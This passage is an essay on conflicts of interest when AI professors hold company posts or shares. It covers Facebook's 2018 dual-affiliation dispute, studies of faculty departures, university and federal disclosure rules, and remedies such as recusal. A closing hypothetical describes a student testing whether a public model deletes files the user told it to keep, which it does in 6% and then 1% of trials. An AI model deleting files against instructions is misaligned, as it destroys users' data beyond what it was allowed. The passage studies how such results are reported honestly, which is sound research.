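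An alignment professor with access to an unreleased model might find a dangerous behaviour in time for the company to correct it. The correction would make users safer even if confidentiality kept the professor from publishing. An independent professor could publish freely, but only after the model had been released and millions of people had started using it. Abdalla and Abdalla accept a version of this argument, since they say critical research is almost impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets.

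The same examples show the limits of the defence. The public learned about much of Meta's internal research only because employees leaked it. Four current or former staff members alleged that the company had also hidden research on the safety of children using its virtual-reality products. Meta said any deletions were to protect minors' privacy. Whether or not the allegations are correct, a company can know about a problem for years before anyone else does. More capable researchers inside a company help the public only if it acts on their findings or lets them publish.

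Outsiders can also find more than defenders of company ties suggest. Before Kolter had any role at OpenAI, he and his coauthors developed their 2023 attack on publicly available models, then showed that it also worked on the companies' chatbots. The case for inside access is much stronger when researchers need user logs, training data or unreleased models.

A professor may be more willing than an ordinary employee to object publicly, since tenure provides another income. This is one of the better arguments for joint appointments over full-time jobs. But tenure would not protect a professor from a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement, or replace lost shares or access to models. A professor whose students' projects depend on that access may have as much to lose as a full-time employee.

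Nobody appears to have compared the conclusions of alignment professors who are paid by AI laboratories or own shares in them with those of independent researchers studying the same question. Evidence from drug trials gives a reason to expect some difference, but doesn't show how large it would be.

Such a study could collect safety evaluations of the same models and ask readers who did not know the authors' names to rate how serious each paper made the problems sound. Companies may hire professors who were already optimistic about their models, so the study could also compare each professor's papers on the employer's models with their papers on competitors' models. The few professors with joint appointments have probably written too few evaluations for this. Including everyone who works for an AI company would provide more papers, but most of them don't have a professor's freedom to leave.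 The study would still miss any evaluation a company decided not to publish.

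## Divided time, students and the rules on outside work

A conflict of commitment arises when outside work takes time or loyalty that a professor owes to the university and its students. A professor who works at an AI company four days a week can be a poor supervisor even if they own no shares in the company and are willing to criticise it in print. This kind of conflict was central to the 2018 dispute over dual affiliation, Facebook's scheme for sharing professors with universities.

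### The dispute over Facebook's scheme

Three computer science professors, Benjamin Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, argued in a blog post called "You Cannot Serve Two Masters" that the scheme harmed students and held back research and innovation, according to Axios.

A joint appointment may leave a professor too little time for students. On an 80–20 split like Yann LeCun's, a professor with a 40-hour week has eight hours for the university. If one course takes six hours a week with preparation, and five doctoral students get an hour each, the professor is three hours over, not counting time to read drafts. On a 50–50 split, which Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI proposed as a compromise, the same duties fit easily into 20 hours. The critics Axios interviewed preferred that companies pay for endowed chairs, fellowships and grants, which would keep professors at the university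 full-time.

Facebook said its professors would go on teaching, but some academics are attracted to company posts because they can stop teaching. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who also worked at DeepMind, said his main incentive was the chance to do research full-time without "the drain of other academic duties". Matthews (2018), in *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?*, quotes this from a written statement that DeepMind provided.

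The dispute was also about independence. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon told Axios that academics might ask how social media changes the way people think, while a social network might ask whether people who post sad things use its product longer. Martin Stratmann, president of Germany's Max Planck Society, refused to allow joint appointments because he wanted the society to set its own ethical rules.

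Shanahan denied that a joint appointment put him in a different position from any other employee. But the public expects a professor to give independent advice about a company, which it doesn't usually expect of the company's ordinary employees. A professor can also lose some independence without a second job. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told Matthews that he would not publicly criticise a particular company unless it was doing something really bad, because the university usually had a wider relationship with it.

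LeCun had defended dividing his time between Facebook and NYU since he joined the company. He told the NYU Center for Data Science then that he would still teach and keep his laboratory, students and postdocs. He expected the laboratory to do more research on principles and less on applications. This division was sensible because Facebook had more data and more uses for the results, though a student who wanted to work on applications might have been disappointed.

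He also argued that the scheme let universities keep people they might otherwise lose. Moore's school had about 200 faculty and lost 10 to 15 a year to industry, while gaining only about five from it. Companies offered specialists in autonomous systems three to five times their university pay. Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington had called the recruitment of top faculty a tragedy of the commons, but he supports joint posts. "Having half a faculty member is better than having zero," he says in *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024), from UIDP, an organisation of universities and companies that work together.

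Whether Lazowska is right depends on how many of these professors would really have left. Suppose ten professors take half-time company posts. If six of them would otherwise have resigned, the university keeps three full-time posts' worth of work that it would have lost, and gives up two from the four who would have stayed. If only three would have resigned, it keeps one and a half and gives up three and a half. The university breaks even when half would have left. On an 80–20 split, it breaks even only if 80% would have left, so the retention argument is much weaker for arrangements like LeCun's. (This ignores replacement hires and any money from the company.)

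Facebook's promise to take only one or two people from each university is also less reassuring when several companies are recruiting. By January 2024, 19 of the 75 tenure-track faculty at the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science had joint posts with companies including Google Cloud, Meta and NVIDIA. If each spent a third to a half of their time at the company, the school lost the equivalent of six to ten full-time professors.

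Company money and computers may compensate students for seeing less of their supervisor, if the company stays interested throughout a doctorate. Smith (2025) reports that Meta cut about 600 positions from its AI division in October 2025. LeCun left soon afterwards.

LeCun's comparison with medicine and law is only partly convincing. A professor of surgery often trains students while operating at a teaching hospital, but a company laboratory has no general duty to teach. Medicine also has much stricter rules on financial interests. James Williams, a former Google advertising strategist, told Matthews that researchers funded by technology companies were not yet as sensitive to conflicts of interest as pharmaceutical researchers. Anyone who defends joint appointments by pointing to medicine should probably accept similar rules on financial interests.

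### Start-ups founded by the students left behind

The best evidence on what students lose comes from professors who left their universities, fully or partly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) counted 211 such departures among AI faculty at North American universities between 2004 and 2018, with 149 professors taking jobs in industry and 62 founding AI start-ups. They then studied 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI companies.

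They found that universities that had lost more tenured AI professors later produced fewer founders, who also raised less money. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures four to six years before a class graduated was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders in that class and 20% less early-stage funding, or about $1.66 million less than the average. The effects were strongest for professors of deep learning and for those from the top ten computer science departments.

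Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin think this is because students who had already enrolled could learn something from the professor before the departure. This explanation fits doctoral students, who take five years or more, but it fits students on a two-year master's course less well, because a professor who left three years before they graduated had left before they arrived.

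Gofman and Jin checked several other explanations. The best doctoral students did not seem to avoid the affected universities, judging by where winners of prestigious AI fellowships enrolled. A local slump is unlikely to be the cause, since 87% of the founders started their companies in a different city from their university. The departures also did not reduce the number of start-ups in other areas of information technology, which should have fallen if the whole university had been in decline. Together these checks make a causal reading fairly plausible. However, a graduate who takes a well-paid job instead of founding a company counts as a loss in this study, even if they learned just as much.

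The study is less informative about joint appointments because its main estimates combine professors who left completely with those who kept a university post. *The AI brain drain*, an article from Gofman's own Simon Business School about the study's first draft, listed the difference between these groups as an open question. A professor who is still present two days a week might harm students less than one who has left, but this may not be true of a professor who keeps the title but has stopped teaching.

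More recent research, such as Miserocchi and colleagues' 2026 study of computer scientists who moved to large companies, follows the researchers and not their students. Nobody appears to have compared students whose professors hold joint posts with similar students of full-time professors. A useful study would record how often students in both groups met their supervisors, how long they took to graduate and what they did next.

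Departures are only one reason for the shortage of AI professors. According to Inside Higher Ed, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, attributed the shortage to universities hiring too slowly to keep up with student demand, and found that AI experts were still interested in academic careers. Companies also compete for new PhDs before they become professors. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports salaries in the high six figures and sometimes seven. Joint appointments for established professors do not keep these graduates in universities, unless the prospect of having both jobs later persuades some to stay.

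### What a university allows

Many universities let professors consult for one day a week. Longer commitments usually need special approval, and the University of Washington is one example of how the rules have changed. In 1999 its computer science department circulated extracts from the faculty code as *UW Faculty Code Regarding "Involvement with Commercial Enterprise, Deeper than Consulting"*. The code advised against approving posts in a company's line management or day-to-day operations, or "a key, continuing role in the scientific and technical efforts" of the company, which describes the role of a professor who leads research at an AI laboratory.

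By about 2016, the department had obtained a formal exception to the university's leave policy. The ordinary policy applies for the first two years. After that, a professor can spend up to 33% of their time on leave indefinitely, or up to 50% for four years. After those four years, the professor can reduce the leave to 33%, or resign half of the faculty post and continue in both jobs. UIDP also mentions several other options. The school reviews and renews each arrangement every year. The limits UIDP describes would not let a professor keep a full faculty post while spending 80% of the week at a company for a decade.

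Professors also need permission for the outside work itself. Guidelines from another University of Washington department require a separate approval form from anyone who takes unpaid leave to do paid work elsewhere. The form gives the chair a chance to ask who will teach the professor's courses before the professor signs a contract.

Ownership of inventions is simplest when the two jobs are separate. Guidance from the University of Houston tells professors with companies to keep them separate from their university laboratories. A student cannot work in a professor's research group and intern at that professor's company at the same time. Otherwise, it might be impossible to tell which employer had paid for an idea.

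Doctoral students who take company jobs during their studies face the same problem. According to UIDP's *PhD students working in industry as a part of their PhD studies* (2022), the company owns everything they develop while it employs them. UIDP also expects some of what they learn there to influence the rest of their doctorate. A student could therefore return to the university knowing how to solve a thesis problem but not be free to publish the code.

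At the Allen School, questions about conflict of commitment come up more often than questions about intellectual property. When a student works with a jointly employed professor as part of the professor's company work, the school adds a second faculty adviser. Lazowska says there have been no significant problems, but this is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because he helped to promote the scheme and a student who depends on a professor's recommendation may not complain.

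### Federal and conference rules

The main American rule on financial conflicts in research covers work funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. Since its 2011 revision, the rule (42 CFR Part 50, Subpart F) has required researchers to tell their university about significant financial interests related to their university responsibilities. An interest in a company listed on a stock market is significant if the past year's pay and the current value of any shares total more than $5,000. For an unlisted company, pay of more than $5,000 or any shareholding is significant. Interests held by a spouse or dependent children also count.

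The university then decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the design, conduct or reporting of the funded research. If so, it has to manage the conflict and report it to the funding agency. It might appoint an independent monitor, change the research plan, remove the researcher from part of the project or require them to sell the shares.

Whether the rule applies depends on who funds the research. It covers a study of medical chatbots if the National Institutes of Health funds it, but not if an AI company pays for it. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science, has separate requirements for its own grants. No comparable federal rule covers AI research that has only private funding. A university may apply one policy to all its research, but that policy does not bind researchers who work only for a company.

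Conference rules partly fill this gap. The 2025 template for NeurIPS papers requires authors to declare both the funding for their work and related financial interests outside it. Reviewers aren't supposed to know who the authors are, so authors add the declaration only to the final paper. Reviewers therefore judge a safety evaluation without knowing whether its author owns shares in the company that built the model. A conference could avoid this by telling reviewers only that an author has a financial interest in a company whose product the paper tests, although this might reveal who the authors are.

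Conferences may also be reluctant to enforce strict rules on their sponsors' employees. Kirkham (2022) points out in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* that industry also pays for much of the field's research, directly or indirectly.

### Disclosure and stronger remedies

Disclosing a conflict of interest is the easiest remedy, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the people they advised discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough.

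Suppose, as a made-up example, that a jar contains $18. An adviser with a hidden incentive suggests $22, and the guesser believes it. When the adviser has to disclose the incentive, they suggest $26, and the guesser takes off $2 and guesses $24. The guess is now $6 too high instead of $4, even though the guesser knows about the incentive.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they feel disclosure gives them moral permission to mislead, since the other person has been warned. They may also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect the other person to apply. Researchers have more to lose than the advisers in the experiment, because other scientists can check their data and remember who was wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence that readers struggle to correct for a conflict than that professors will exaggerate after declaring one. Disclosure is still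 worth having, since editors and universities can't use the other remedies for a conflict they don't know about.

Recusal means a person with a conflict of interest steps aside from a decision. If somebody else can take over, this deals with the bias itself, which people may be unable to set aside by trying. A psychology abstract quoted by Farnam Street, a blog about decision-making, reports that ties to an interested party influenced people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective.

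Recusal suits peer review, hiring and thesis assessment. Conferences already try to avoid assigning papers to reviewers at the same institution as an author, and for a professor with two posts, the company should count as an institution too. But that rule would still let the professor review a competitor's paper. Recusal also helps little with the professor's own research, because they would have to give up the project.

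Limits on shares reduce what a professor can gain from a favourable result. A limit needs to include shares that the professor will receive only by staying at the company for another year or two, because these also give the professor a reason to avoid a quarrel with the company. If the company is unlisted, the professor may not be able to sell shares straight away. The company could replace the shares with a higher salary, which the limit doesn't cover, but the professor's wealth would no longer rise and fall with the company's reputation.

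A guaranteed right to publish matters most for work inside a company. In 2018 Jitendra Malik told Axios that Facebook did not hold researchers back from publishing unflattering results. DeepMind's spokeswoman did not answer when Matthews asked whether professors with joint posts faced restrictions on publishing. The companies have since become more closed, and Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) describes corporate AI laboratories as "turning inward". A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start.

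A professor could ask for a contract that gives the company, say, 60 days to remove confidential information from a paper or fix a dangerous fault, but no power to change the conclusions. This would protect a finished paper, but the company could still end the professor's access to its models afterwards. The contract should therefore also guarantee access until the professor's current students have graduated.

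A second supervisor protects the student more than the research. They can notice that a student hasn't seen the first supervisor for a month, or that the thesis has drifted towards the company's interests. They need to be independent of the company and have enough authority to approve the thesis and write a credible job reference. A second supervisor who only signs an annual form would make little difference. In a specialised subject, the independent supervisor may know much less than the one with the conflict of interest.

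### A professor with shares and a student testing the model

Suppose Nora is a professor who spends a third of her time at an unlisted AI company and owns $400,000 of its shares. Her doctoral student, Sam, works only at the university, and a charitable foundation funds his research. He is testing whether the company's latest public model deletes files he has told it to keep. It deletes them in 18 of 300 trials, or 6%.

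Nora thinks Sam's instructions were ambiguous. Sam rewrites them and reruns the test, and this time the model deletes files in 3 of 300 attempts, or 1%. Nora suggests putting the 1% figure in the abstract and the 6% figure in an appendix.

Her advice may be good, because unclear instructions in a test can make a model look worse than it is. But ordinary users also write unclear instructions, so 6% may be closer to what they will experience. It would be more revealing to know whether Nora would have asked for a second test if the first result had been 1%, because someone who looks for mistakes only in unwelcome results will produce biased research even if every correction is justified. Sam can't easily raise this with her, since he needs her reference and may want a job at her company.

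Few of the existing rules would help Sam. The Public Health Service rule does not apply because the money comes from a foundation. If it had come from the National Institutes of Health, Nora would have had to report her shares, whatever their value, and the university would have had to decide whether they created a conflict. The university has approved her outside post, but its review was mainly meant to check that she has time for her duties. Even the Allen School's requirement for a second adviser might not apply, since Sam is not part of her company work. If NeurIPS accepts the paper, Nora will declare her shares in the final version, after the reviewers have made their decision.

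If Nora disclosed her interest in the company, readers would have reason to be suspicious but wouldn't know whether to believe 6% or 1%. If she sold her shares, she would still depend on the company for part of her salary. The best remedy is for Nora to recuse herself and for Sam to have a second supervisor, a professor with no tie to the company. That professor should agree the instructions and the number of attempts with Sam before he starts, and decide with him how to report the results. Nora could still give technical advice, preferably in writing. Sam would then publish both figures with equal prominence and explain how the instructions differed.

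This has little downside because the model is public, so Sam doesn't need Nora's access. To test an unreleased model, he would also need the company to agree in writing that he could use it until he finished and publish after a fixed delay. Without that agreement he should choose another topic, because the company could hold up his thesis. He should also finish the evaluation before accepting any part-time job there, or the company might own the test he designed to check its model.
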